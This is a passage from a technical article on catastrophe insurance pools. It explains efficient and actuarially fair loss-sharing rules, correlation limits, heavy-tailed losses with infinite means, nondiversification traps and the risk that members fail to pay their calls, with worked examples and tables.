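| 4 | 50 | 0.2 | 29.2% | receives 0.092 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.3 | 58.5% | receives 0.285 |

Company 5 has most of the pool's risk tolerance, so it pays 58.5 percent of every loss, although it brings in only 30 percent of the expected loss. The fixed payment compensates it for the difference. Companies 1, 2 and 3 therefore pay companies 4 and 5 a total of 0.377, which is effectively an insurance premium, even in a year without losses.

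To rule out such payments, the members can require every call to be at least zero. They can also cap each call at w_i, member i's wealth. (In a combined scheme, the cap is the wealth left after the insurance premium.) Niakh and colleagues impose both limits, and Borch's condition then has three parts:

- if member i pays nothing, a_i v_i'(0) is at least Λ(s);
- if the call is between zero and w_i, a_i v_i'(T_i(s)) equals Λ(s);
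- if member i pays everything it has, a_i v_i'(w_i) is at most Λ(s).

A member pays nothing if its first euro would add more to the weighted sum than another euro from a member who is already paying. A member who has reached the cap has no more to give, even though another euro from it would add less to the sum than a euro from any member who can still pay.

The resulting rule divides losses in layers. As the total grows from zero, Λ rises, and the member with the smallest a_i v_i'(0) pays alone at first. When Λ reaches the next member's threshold, the two split each further euro in proportion to their risk tolerance, and so on. A member that reaches its cap pays no more, and the others split what follows. Wilson's rule therefore holds only among the members between their limits.

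With calls of at least zero and no caps, Buhlmann and Jewell's five companies divide losses as follows.

| Part of the total loss | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 | Company 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.06 | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.06 to 0.28 | 16.7% | 83.3% | – | – | – |
| 0.28 to 0.71 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 71.4% | – | – |
| 0.71 to 0.95 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 70.4% | – |
| Above 0.95 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 58.5% |

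The most cautious company pays the smallest losses alone because, with each company's average cost fixed, it would rather pay small amounts often than risk a large bill. Ordinary insurance is similar in that the customer pays a deductible, the insurer pays the next part of the loss and a reinsurer pays the largest losses. Buhlmann and Jewell note that a company with far more risk tolerance than the others would become the reinsurer, covering almost everything above some threshold.

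This example has a technical flaw, which is that every company's expected disutility is infinite. The total loss has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2, and exponential disutility grows much faster than the tail probabilities shrink. The rule still divides each total efficiently, but expected disutility can't be used to compare it with other rules. Capping calls at the members' wealth removes this problem, because a pool cannot collect more than its members own.

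Niakh (2023) sets a different limit, under which no member pays more than the largest loss they could suffer themselves. His disutility functions become infinitely steep at that limit. They are flat at zero, so everyone pays something towards even the smallest loss and there are no layers.

### How fairness selects one rule

Different weights give different efficient rules, and Borch's condition does not determine which one to use. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the rule unchanged, so a pool of n members has n − 1 weights to choose.

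Borch thought the members would have to bargain. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), he found that if every insurer takes the price of risk as given, the market does not in general reach a Pareto-optimal result. Buhlmann and Jewell found none of the proposed market and bargaining solutions completely satisfactory. They argued that insurers in a pool also expect that none of them will profit from the others in the long run, and they turned this expectation into a condition. In its simplest form, it is actuarial fairness:

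E[T_i(S)] = E[X_i] for every member i.

Their version also allows a loading that gives some outcomes extra weight, as long as all members use the same one.

Each of the n members has a fairness condition, but calls always add up to the total loss, so if n − 1 members pay a fair amount on average, the last one does too. That leaves n − 1 conditions for n − 1 free weights. Buhlmann and Jewell prove that a solution exists, which equal counts alone do not guarantee. For risk-averse members and a bounded total loss, exactly one rule is both fair and Pareto-optimal.

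Their proof uses an idea from David Gale's work on dividing an uncertain harvest. Among all fair rules, they look for the one that minimises the sum over members of

E[ ∫ ln v_i'(y) dy ], with y running from 0 to T_i.

At the minimum, any member whose call is between its limits satisfies ln v_i'(T_i) = m_i + n(s), where m_i is the multiplier on that member's fairness condition and n(s) is the multiplier on the requirement that calls add up to s. Taking exponentials gives e^(−m_i) v_i'(T_i) = e^(n(s)), which is Borch's condition with a weight of e^(−m_i). The fair rule that minimizes the sum is therefore also efficient. It is unique because ln v_i' increases with the call, so the sum is strictly convex and has at most one minimum.

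Members do need the probabilities to set fair weights, because they use them to calculate expected losses and expected calls. If losses are heavy-tailed, one bad year can change those estimates considerably, as Hurricane Katrina did for the US flood programme, and the fair weights change with them. A member that pays a fair amount on average can still be worse off than it would be alone if its calls vary more than its own losses.

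### The two regions worked out

Niakh and colleagues solve the two-region case exactly, without an insurer. Both regions have exponential disutility, with a risk tolerance of 1 for region 1 and 2 for region 2. The total loss is zero with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 14.5, everything the two regions own. This makes complete destruction as likely as slight damage, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple.

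Let ζ be the logarithm of a_2/a_1, and suppose it is slightly negative, so region 2 has the smaller weight. Marginal disutility at zero is 1 for both regions, so region 2 starts paying first. It pays alone until Λ reaches a_1, at which point its call is 2 ln(a_1/a_2), or −2ζ. From then on, region 1 pays a third of each extra euro:

T_1(s) = (s + 2ζ)/3.

Region 1 reaches its cap of 4.5 when s = 13.5 − 2ζ, and region 2 pays the rest.

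The fairness condition determines ζ. Region 1's expected call is the area under its call between 0 and 14.5, divided by 14.5 and multiplied by the 0.8 probability that there is a loss. The sloping part of the call contributes an area of 13.5 × 4.5/2 = 30.375, and the flat part at the cap contributes 4.5 × (1 + 2ζ). The expected call must equal region 1's expected loss of 1.8:

(0.8/14.5) × [30.375 + 4.5 × (1 + 2ζ)] = 1.8.

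The solution is ζ = −0.25. When the weights add up to one, region 1's weight is about 0.56 and region 2's is about 0.44. Region 2 pays the first 0.5 alone. The regions then split losses 1:2 until region 1 reaches its cap at 14.0.

| Total loss | Region 1 pays | Region 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 14.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

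We can check that the result is fair by averaging each region's payments. Region 1 pays nothing over the first 0.5 of the range and 4.5 over the last 0.5, and its payment rises steadily in between. Its average payment in years with a loss is therefore half of 4.5, or 2.25. Losses occur in eight years out of ten, so its average over all years is 1.8. Region 2 pays, on average, the remaining 4.0 of the expected total of 5.8.

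Borch's condition also holds. When the total loss is 5, the weighted marginal disutility is 0.562 × e^1.5 for region 1 and 0.438 × e^1.75 for region 2, both about 2.52.

This pattern holds only if region 1's expected loss is between about 1.68 and 1.92 (with the expected total still 5.8). Above that range, region 1 would pay the smallest losses alone, and below it, region 2 would reach its cap first. Revising one region's expected loss by 7 percent can therefore change who pays first, although it moves most calls by less than 0.2. (Niakh and colleagues' printed formula for region 1's call below that range has a minus sign that should be a plus. As printed, the call would jump when region 1 starts to pay.)

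### Finding the weights for many members

With hundreds of members, nobody can solve the equations by hand. Niakh and colleagues use an algorithm that works from simulated losses:

1. Simulate many years of losses for all members together, so that the sample includes the correlation between them. Record each member's average loss and the total in every year.
2. Start with random weights that add up to one.
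3. For a range of values of Λ, calculate every member's call from Borch's condition and the two limits. The sum of the calls is the total loss that corresponds to that value of Λ.
4. Use these results to calculate each member's average call over the simulated totals.
5. Raise the weight of the member who is overcharged the most, and lower the weight of the one who is undercharged the most by the same amount.
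6. Repeat from step 3 until the weights hardly change.

In the two-region example, equal starting weights overcharge region 1 by 0.12. Raising region 1's weight corrects this, but raising it too far undercharges the region.

| Weight of region 1 | Region 2 pays alone up to | Region 1 reaches its cap at | Expected call, region 1 | Expected call, region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 13.5 | 1.92 | 3.88 |
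| 0.56 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 1.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.62 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.68 | 4.12 |

With more members, step 5 can loop endlessly if the algorithm corrects only two members at a time, because one member may be heavily overcharged while many others are each slightly undercharged. Niakh and colleagues avoid this by adjusting several of the most mischarged members at once.

Niakh's earlier method updates all the weights in every round. It calculates Λ(s) from the current weights, then holds Λ(s) fixed and finds the weight that would make each member's expected call fair. The calls no longer add up to the total, so the method recalculates Λ(s) and repeats. Niakh proves that, under his assumptions about disutility, this reaches the fair and efficient rule from any positive starting weights. In a test with 1,000 members who differed in risk tolerance and expected loss, it needed only two rounds. The test losses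 were independent, which makes the distribution of the total easier to calculate. For correlated storm damage, simulation is more practical.

If every member has exponential disutility and there are no caps, Buhlmann and Jewell offer a shortcut for calculating the thresholds. Members enter in order of expected loss divided by risk tolerance, highest ratio first. Because this order is known from the start, the thresholds can be calculated one at a time, beginning with the last member to enter. Region 2, with a ratio of 2, does enter before region 1, with a ratio of 1.8.

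### Simpler rules

The fair and efficient rule requires the members to know one another's disutility functions, which nobody can observe. A member could also benefit from claiming to be more cautious than it is, because it would then bear a smaller share of the largest losses at the same expected cost. Pools can avoid both problems with a rule that ignores preferences.

Under *proportional shares*, member i always pays the same fraction of the total:

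T_i = (E[X_i]/E[S]) × S.

Dhaene, Kazzi and Valdez report that this rule, like the equal split, is widely used. It is fair by construction, and members need to know only their expected losses to use it.

Proportional shares are also efficient if all members have the same power disutility, v(x) = x^(1+σ)/(1+σ). Each member's risk tolerance is then T_i/σ, which is proportional to the member's call, T_i. By Wilson's rule, a member who has paid 30 percent of the total so far also pays 30 percent of the next euro, so the shares never change. For the split to be fair, they must equal the members' shares of the expected loss. With exponential disutility, proportional shares are efficient if every member has the same ratio of expected loss to risk tolerance and no call reaches its cap.

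The *conditional mean rule*, which Michel Denuit and Jan Dhaene introduced to actuarial science in 2012, charges each member the average loss it would have in years with the observed total:

T_i = E[X_i | S].

If very large totals come mostly from one member's earthquakes, that member pays most of each such total. The rule is fair because each member's payment, E[X_i | S], averages out over all totals to its expected loss, E[X_i]. But to apply the rule, the members need to know the joint distribution of their losses, including how they are correlated. The information given for the two regions, for example, is not enough.

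The conditional mean rule can also fail to share anything. Suppose town A loses 10 million euros with probability 0.1 and town B independently loses 20 million with probability 0.1. Each possible total then shows which towns had losses, so each town pays its own loss under the rule. The table shows town A's call under four rules, in millions. The fair and efficient rule is calculated for towns with equal, constant risk tolerance, where neither can pay more than its largest possible loss.

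| Rule | No damage | Only A damaged (total 10) | Only B damaged (total 20) | Both damaged (total 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Conditional mean | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Covariance rule | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Fair and efficient | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Town A's expected call is 1 million under all four rules. Under the conditional mean rule, its call falls from 10 million to 0 when the total loss rises from 10 million to 20 million. No efficient rule can do this, because Λ rises with the total and no member's call falls when Λ rises. Both towns would prefer proportional shares, which cost them the same on average and vary less. When losses can take many different values, it is harder to tell from the total who suffered the damage, so the conditional mean rule shares more of the risk.

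Denuit and Dhaene used a different standard of efficiency, under which a rule is inefficient only if another rule could make the calls less variable without changing their averages. Niakh points out that neither this standard nor the one based on disutility is stricter than the other. The conditional mean rule is inefficient by both standards in the two-town example.

The covariance rule, which Dhaene, Kazzi and Valdez also describe, is a compromise. Each member pays its expected loss plus a share of the difference between the actual and expected totals. The share is cov(X_i, S)/var(S), which is larger for members whose losses add more to the variability of the total. Members need variances and covariances but not the full joint distribution. However, calls can be negative. In the example, town A pays town B 0.4 million in a year without damage.

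| Rule | What the members must know | Actuarially fair? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Only the number of members | If expected losses are equal | If risk tolerances are equal and no cap applies |
| Proportional shares | Expected losses | Yes | In the special cases above |
| Conditional mean | Joint distribution of all losses | Yes | Not in general |
| Fair and efficient | Expected losses, distribution of the total, disutility functions and wealth | Yes | Yes |

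For the two regions, proportional shares come close to the fair and efficient rule. Region 1 would pay 31 percent of every loss, and its call would never differ by more than 0.16 from its call under the fair and efficient rule. Region 1 would prefer proportional shares, under which its risk is as bad as a certain cost of 2.77 a year, compared with 2.86 under the fair and efficient rule. Region 2 would prefer the fair and efficient rule, under which its equivalent cost is 6.25, compared with 6.34 under proportional shares. Another efficient rule, under which region 2 pays the first 0.795 alone, would be better for both regions than proportional shares. But each region would gain less than 0.1 percent, and the rule would not be fair because it would lower region 1's expected call to 1.73.

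The five companies differ much more, and proportional shares would suit them badly. Company 1 contributes 10 percent of the pool's expected loss but has only 0.6 percent of its risk tolerance. If the total loss were 20 times the average, Company 1 would pay 2.0 times the average total loss under proportional shares, but less than 0.25 times under the fair and efficient rule.

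## When pooling lowers risk and when it raises it

A sharing rule divides the total loss but cannot change it, so the benefit of joining a pool depends on the joint distribution of the members' losses. Correlation between losses limits how much pooling can reduce each member's risk. When losses have very heavy tails, joining a pool can be riskier than having no cover.

### The floor that correlation sets

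Suppose n members split the total loss equally, each member's loss has variance σ², and every pair of losses has correlation ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Each member pays S/n, so dividing by n² gives the variance of a call:

Var(S/n) = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As the pool grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ², which adding members cannot remove. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of each member's call is as follows.

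| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.2 between members' losses, a pool of any size reduces variance no further than five independent members would. In general, a pool with correlation ρ reduces variance no further than 1/ρ independent members would.

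In Charpentier and Le Maux's region, where catastrophes can bankrupt the insurer, the correlation between inhabitants' losses is about 0.2 when δ is 0.9. Each inhabitant has a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000, and a catastrophe comes one year in twenty. If a very large number of inhabitants shared their losses, each would pay about 69 in an ordinary year and 690 in a catastrophe year, and adding more people would not change either amount.

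Adding members from other regions would lower the risk. If a pool draws equally from m similar regions whose catastrophes are independent, the lowest possible variance falls from ρσ² to ρσ²/m. With five regions and a ρ of 0.2, the lowest possible standard deviation falls from 0.45σ to 0.2σ. Nguyen and colleagues note that catastrophe pools typically combine distant regions or different perils for this reason.

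### Why a finite mean makes sharing safe

Correlation reduces the benefit of sharing but can't turn it into a cost, as long as the members' losses have the same distribution and the averages involved are finite. A risk-averse member's disutility function v is convex, so the disutility of an average loss is never more than the average of the disutilities:

v((X_1 + … + X_n)/n) ≤ (v(X_1) + … + v(X_n))/n.

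Taking expectations of both sides gives E[v(S/n)] ≤ E[v(X_1)], so a member's expected disutility is no higher in the pool than alone. This holds regardless of how the losses depend on one another.

*Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) reviews several stronger results of this kind. If losses have a finite mean and are exchangeable, meaning that members could swap places without changing the joint distribution, a more even split is never more variable than a less even one. The conditional mean rule makes every member's cost less variable or leaves it unchanged, however the losses depend on each other.

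Pooling can make a town's payments less variable even though the town pays more often. On its own, each of the ten towns has a 10 percent chance of losing 100. If their losses are independent and they share them equally, each has a 65 percent chance of paying something, but only a 7 percent chance of paying 30 or more and a 0.16 percent chance of paying 50 or more.

### When the mean is infinite

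If the expected loss is infinite, both sides of the inequality E[v(S/n)] ≤ E[v(X_1)] are infinite, so it no longer shows that sharing helps. The probabilities have to be compared directly.

Take two independent losses that are each at least 1 and satisfy P(X > x) = 1/x, which is a tail exponent of 1. A member who keeps its own loss pays more than 10 with probability 10 percent. If the two members split the total, each pays more than 10 when the total exceeds 20. To find the probability that the total exceeds some amount s, add the chance that the first loss exceeds s − 1 to the chance that it is smaller but the second makes up the difference:

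P(X_1 + X_2 > s) = 1/(s − 1) + ∫ (1/x²) × 1/(s − x) dx, with x running from 1 to s − 1.

The integral has an exact solution. Setting s = 2t gives the probability that half the total exceeds t:

P(S/2 > t) = 1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²).

The first term is the probability that a single loss exceeds t. The second term is positive for every t above 1, so sharing makes a payment above t more likely. For t = 10, the second term is ln(19)/200, or about 1.5 percentage points, which raises the probability from 10 to about 11.5 percent.

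Suppose two members split every loss equally, and each loss follows P(X > x) = x^(−α). A single loss must then be twice as large to leave a member with the same bill. When α = 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely, but either of two losses could now reach that size, so these effects cancel. Two moderate losses can also add up to a large one, which makes a large bill more likely than it would be without pooling. Whether pooling raises or lowers risk depends on α, as the table shows.

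| Tail exponent | Arrangement | Pays more than 2 | Pays more than 10 | Pays more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alone | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | Half of two losses | 28% | 0.62% | 0.005% |
| 1 | Alone | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | Half of two losses | 64% | 11.5% | 1.03% |
| 0.5 | Alone | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.5 | Half of two losses | 87% | 44% | 14% |

With n independent members and a large enough t, sharing multiplies each member's probability of paying more than t by about n^(1−α), because a very large total usually comes from one huge loss. Any of the n members could suffer that loss, but it must exceed nt, rather than t, to make each member pay more than t. For ten members, an exponent α of 2 cuts the probability to a tenth, while an exponent of 0.7 doubles it.

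### Why members refuse to share but outsiders can help

In *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), Chen, Embrechts and Wang build a market on a result they had already proved. For independent Pareto losses with the same exponent of 1 or less, any weighted average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount. The same holds for some negatively dependent losses, which people usually regard as ideal for pooling. A member who prefers a smaller loss to a larger one therefore has reason to refuse to share, even without being risk-averse.

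In the market, each member starts with one loss and can buy or sell parts of any loss at a price. Chen and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, all losses have the same price and no member holds a mixture of losses. Members may swap whole losses, but nobody gains from it. If the losses instead have finite means and all members judge risk by the average of their worst outcomes, there is an equilibrium in which every member takes a proportional share of every loss.

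The result changes when outsiders with no losses of their own enter the market. Suppose each member's loss follows P(X > x) = 1/x. Members measure risk by the loss exceeded one year in ten, which is 10. Outsiders are less cautious and use the loss exceeded one year in five, which is 5. There are four outsiders for every member, and changing one's exposure by a fraction b of a loss costs 5b².

Chen and colleagues' formulas then give a price of 6 per whole loss. Each outsider takes a tenth of one member's loss and receives 0.6 for it, which is more than the 0.5 of risk and 0.05 of cost it takes on. The member keeps 60 percent of its loss, which counts as risk of 6, pays 2.4 to the outsiders and bears a cost of 0.8. These add up to 9.2, down from 10 without pooling, so everyone gains.

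Splitting a loss into pieces does no harm in itself, even when the loss has an infinite mean. With such losses, pooling raises risk when each person holds pieces of many different losses while their total exposure stays the same. Members of a closed pool can't avoid this, because another member must take on any piece that one gives up, in addition to their own. Insurers' owners, taxpayers outside the disaster area and investors can start with no exposure, but they must be willing to bear the risk at a price the members will pay.

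### Losses driven by a common shock

Independent losses are a poor model of a storm that hits every member, so Miao and colleagues write each loss as X_i = R × Y_i, where R is the severity of a common shock and Y_i is the member's own damage factor. The shock is independent of the damage factors, but the factors can depend on one another in any way.

Their main theorem gives an exact condition on the shock. Sharing raises every percentile of a member's loss, or at best leaves it unchanged, for every possible set of damage factors if and only if the function

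u ↦ P(R > 1/u)

is concave for u > 0. Here, sharing means that a member replaces its own loss with a mixture, and the comparison is with the same mixture of the separate losses' percentiles. If the shock has a Pareto tail, the function is proportional to u^α for small u, so it can be concave only if α is at most 1. A shock that fails the condition can still produce a penalty, for example when the individual damage factors are independent and have sufficiently heavy tails themselves.

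Pooling can raise the risk of a large bill even though it makes the damage factor less variable. Suppose two towns face the same shock R, with P(R > r) = 1/r for r ≥ 1, and each town's loss is R times its own damage factor, which is independently 1 or 9 with equal probability. A town alone loses more than 6 with probability 58 percent, because this is certain if its factor is 9 and has a one-in-six chance if its factor is 1. If the towns share their losses equally, their average factor is 1, 5 or 9, and each pays more than 6 with probability 71 percent. The increase comes from the cases where one town has a factor of 9 and the other has a factor of 1. Sharing then lowers the first town's chance of paying more than 6 from 100 to 83 percent, but raises the second town's from 17 to 83 percent.

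Sharing makes no difference in this example for payments above 9. In Miao and colleagues' simulation, the effect of sharing also shrank as the percentile rose. They drew 100 million sets of losses, with a common shock and a tail exponent of 0.9, for three members holding 20, 30 and 50 percent of the pool's exposure. They tested an equal mixture of the three losses, a scheme in which each member kept 70 percent of its own loss and pooled the rest, and the conditional mean rule. All three raised every member's loss at every percentile from the 10th to the 90th.

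The equal mixture is the worst of the fixed mixtures considered. In this model, an exact formula for its percentiles gives the following losses per unit of exposure.

| Percentile | Own loss | Equal mixture of three | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.12 | 0.32 | 155% |
| 50th | 1.16 | 1.49 | 28% |
| 90th | 11.9 | 12.6 | 6% |
| 99th | 166 | 171 | 3% |

The last rows matter most to someone worried about ruin. The pool does not help in a catastrophe, but its penalty in those rows is small because the exponent is so close to 1.

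Correlation between losses can reduce the risk that pooling adds. In another of Miao and colleagues' simulations, with 100 losses and an exponent of 0.8, an even mixture had higher percentiles when the losses were independent than when a common shock linked them.

Some kinds of positive dependence can remove the penalty at certain percentiles. Miao and colleagues construct two losses that are always either both in their lowest 80 percent of outcomes or both in their highest 20 percent. Within the lower group neither loss can be very large, so averaging has some of its usual benefits. The effect of a catastrophe on a pool therefore depends on the form of the dependence. A single correlation coefficient can't describe that form, and the coefficient is undefined when the variance is infinite.

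### Which catastrophe losses have infinite means

The loss from a disaster is limited by the total value of what it could destroy, so every real loss has a finite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* defends infinite-mean models on the grounds that they often fit the data better over the observed range. A modeller can cut off the tail at some maximum loss, but the results may then depend heavily on the maximum chosen.

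| Losses | Estimated tail exponent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Floods in Florida | 0.56 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Floods in California | 0.65 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Floods in New York | 0.72 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | 0.85 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.92) | Chen and colleagues |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | 0.92 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.16) | Chen and colleagues |
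| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
| Major damage, default values in a Swiss solvency document | 1 to 2 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |

The flood, wildfire and marine figures come from the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest losses. For the wildfires, Chen and colleagues used roughly the largest 5 percent of 10,915 fires between 1983 and 1995. The estimator averages how far the logarithms of these losses lie above the logarithm of the smallest of them. The average is about 1.18, and its reciprocal, 0.85, is the estimated exponent.

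The wildfire interval lies entirely below 1, so these data favour an infinite mean if the tail follows a power law. The marine interval includes 1, and 5 percent of that sample is only about 64 losses. The flood estimates rest on the 55 worst months in each state. The Hill estimator can also be unreliable when the tail isn't close to a pure power law or when successive losses depend on one another. These estimates make infinite-mean models reasonable for some catastrophes, but they do not establish that catastrophe losses in general have exponents below 1.

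Chen and colleagues also tested for the penalty without fitting a model. They rescaled the marine losses to about the size of the wildfire costs and combined the two sets as if they were independent. Up to the 98.5th percentile, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the two separate losses at the same percentile. Above that it was smaller, as it must eventually be in any finite dataset. It remains unclear which of these ranges matters for a pool, since people buy catastrophe cover mainly for the worst outcomes.

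### Capped losses and the nondiversification trap

A cap on each member's loss limits the penalty from pooling but does not remove it. Chen and colleagues show that if no loss can exceed c and n members share losses equally, sharing still makes every call up to c/n more likely. With a cap of 1,000 and ten members, that means calls of up to 100.

The Lévy distribution, which has a tail exponent of 0.5, makes the effect of pool size easy to calculate. The average of n independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as n times one of them. Suppose each member's loss follows this distribution but is capped at 1,000, the value of the member's property. The average loss is then about 49. The chance that a member's bill exceeds the 100 it can comfortably pay depends on the number of members as follows.

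| Members | Chance of a call above 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | Under 1% |

While the pool is small, it behaves as if the mean loss were infinite. Once it has more than ten members, a single loss at the cap is no longer enough to push everyone's call above 100, and averaging starts to lower the risk. But the pool needs about 30 members before they are safer by this measure than they would be alone.

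In *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) model insurers with limited liability that can share heavy-tailed catastrophe risks through a reinsurance market. The value of pooling is U-shaped in the number of risks, falling at first and rising only when the pool becomes large. Because no insurer wants to join a small pool, insurers may refuse to offer catastrophe cover or to join the reinsurance market, even when the market is large enough for all of them to benefit. Ibragimov and colleagues call this deadlock a nondiversification trap and suggest that a central agency could coordinate the move to a large pool.

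The trap depends on how heavy the tail is, how high the cap is and how many independent risks are available. If each member in the example could lose at most 100, even two members would face no call above 100. If the cap were 100,000, the chance of a call above 100 would keep rising until the pool had 1,000 members. Even an enormous pool would leave each member with calls above 100, because the average capped loss would be about 500.

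A limit on what members can pay has a different effect from a cap on what they can lose. Suppose a member's wealth is 100, so it never pays more than that, and ignore who covers the rest. If sharing raises the chance of owing more than any given amount, it also raises the chance of paying more than any given amount below 100. The member's expected disutility is finite, but sharing still raises it, so limited liability alone gives members no reason to share.

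### Pools that cover only part of each loss

A pool can set its own cap by covering only a layer of each loss. Nguyen and colleagues study pools in which each member keeps the part of its loss below an attachment point and the part above a limit, and the pool pays the part in between. The members' losses are independent and have power-law tails, whose exponents may differ. Members pay premiums in proportion to their expected claims, and the premiums add up to a chosen high percentile of the pool's total payout.

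Nguyen and colleagues measure the benefit to a member by adding its premium to the loss it keeps at that percentile, then dividing by its loss without the pool. A ratio below 1 means that joining helps. For the members with the heaviest tails, the attachment point is a fraction ξ of their loss at the chosen percentile. For any other member i, it is a larger fraction, ξ^(α_1/α_i), where α_1 is the smallest exponent in the pool and α_i is member i's exponent. They prove that as the percentile approaches 100, all members can reach their lowest ratios at the same time, and each member's lowest ratio equals its attachment fraction, so members with heavier tails gain more.

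These ratios are too low because the theorem makes the premium vanish in the limit. For example, suppose a pool covers the layer from 300 to 1,000 for two identical members, each with a loss of 1,000 at the 99th percentile. The chance that at least one member loses 1,000 or more is about 2 percent, and when that happens the pool pays at least 700. Its payout at the 99th percentile is therefore at least 700, so each member's premium is at least 350. With the 300 that each member keeps, the total is at least 650, which gives a ratio of at least 0.65 instead of 0.30.

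The mistake is in converting the probability of a large payout into a percentile. The conversion holds the attachment points fixed, although they change with the percentile. When n identical members insure the same layer, the lowest ratio in the limit is ξ + (1 − ξ)/n. This ratio is below 1 for any pool of two or more members and approaches ξ as the pool grows.

Pooling can lower risk here even when means are infinite because the shared layer has an upper limit. If two members with a tail exponent of 0.6 shared their entire losses equally, each one's loss at a very high percentile would rise by about 59 percent. Sharing only the layer from 300 to 1,000 reduces it by 35 percent. The 35 percent figure excludes losses above 1,000, which each member still bears alone.

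Nguyen and colleagues tested such pools on monthly flood damage in Florida, California and New York from 1978 to 2023. They calculated the premiums from the data, so the error in the theorem does not affect the test. Ratios were generally below 1 for every state, at percentiles from 80 to 97.5 and at all the attachment points tried, although all three estimated exponents were well below 1. In the pool of Florida and California, Florida usually gained more than California. Flood damage in Florida and New York tended to rise and fall together, but pooling still helped.

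### Why expected disutility needs a bound

Percentiles describe one point of a distribution, whereas expected disutility takes every outcome into account. With heavy-tailed losses this can make it useless. For a member with disutility e^x,

E[e^X] = 1 + ∫ e^x P(X > x) dx, with x running from 0 upwards.

If P(X > x) falls like x^(−α), the expression inside the integral behaves like e^x/x^α. This grows without limit for any α, so the expected disutility is infinite even when the loss has a finite mean and variance.

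Sharing can't make expected disutility finite. A member of an equal pool pays at least X_1/n, and e^(X_1/n) also has an infinite expectation. An insurer with finite capital can't make it finite either, because the residual loss has no upper limit. Expected disutility is infinite under insurance, pure sharing and the combined scheme, as it is without cover, so it can't be used to rank the four options.

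Capping the loss makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the cap. The table uses a loss with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 and sets any loss above the cap equal to the cap. The last column shows the certain cost that the member would find as bad as the risk.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | Equivalent certain cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 14.1 |

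Raising the upper limit on losses from 5 to 20 adds 8 percent to the average loss but multiplies the equivalent certain cost by more than five. Losses above 5 are rare, but exponential disutility gives them almost all the weight. Niakh and colleagues' simulation of 212 regions is workable because each region's loss has an upper limit, and its disutility figures depend on those limits.

A disutility function that grows more slowly can make expected disutility finite if the tail isn't too heavy. For this kind of loss, x^(1+σ) has a finite expectation when 1 + σ is less than the tail exponent α. If α = 3, the expectation is finite for x² but not for x³. If the mean loss is infinite, every increasing convex disutility function has an infinite expectation, because each eventually grows at least as fast as a straight line.

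Economists met a similar problem in the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize that few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli resolved it with a logarithmic utility function, which gives each extra dollar of winnings less weight. For losses, risk aversion has the opposite effect and gives each extra dollar more weight than the last. Chen and colleagues discuss disutility functions that become flat once a member has lost everything, which keeps expected disutility finite. These functions apply to a member whose liability is limited to its wealth, so the pool must find someone else to pay the rest.

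## When members do not pay what the pool asks

A pool defaults if its members fail to pay their calls. In the year when eight of the ten towns suffer damage, every town owes 80 million euros. The eight damaged towns pay by accepting 20 million each from the pool instead of the 100 million they each lost. Only the two undamaged towns pay cash, and their 160 million is all the money the other eight receive, so the eight get nothing if those two don't pay.

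### Why calls go unpaid

Members may lack the money. If each undamaged town can raise only 50 million, the pool collects 100 million and pays each damaged town 12.5 million instead of 20 million. Under the sharing rule of Niakh and colleagues, when one member reaches its cap, the others cover the rest, so the pool pays in full as long as the members' combined wealth covers the total. The pool can still fall short if it overestimated what members could pay, for example because the disaster also closed businesses and cut the tax revenue a town was counting on.

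Law or contract may also limit how much a pool can ask its members to pay. The California Earthquake Authority, for instance, could charge policyholders at most an extra 20 percent of their premium, according to Mahul. A cap protects members from ruinous bills, but victims bear the rest of the shortfall, as they do when an insurer defaults.

Finally, members who have the money may refuse to pay. The pool may have no legal power to make them, or collecting may cost too much. Mahul cites the economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell, who pointed out that Californian policyholders could avoid the surcharge by cancelling their policies. He adds that the risk of refusal is consistent with how rare assessment mutuals are. These insurers charge nothing in advance and bill their members after losses.

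### What keeps a member paying

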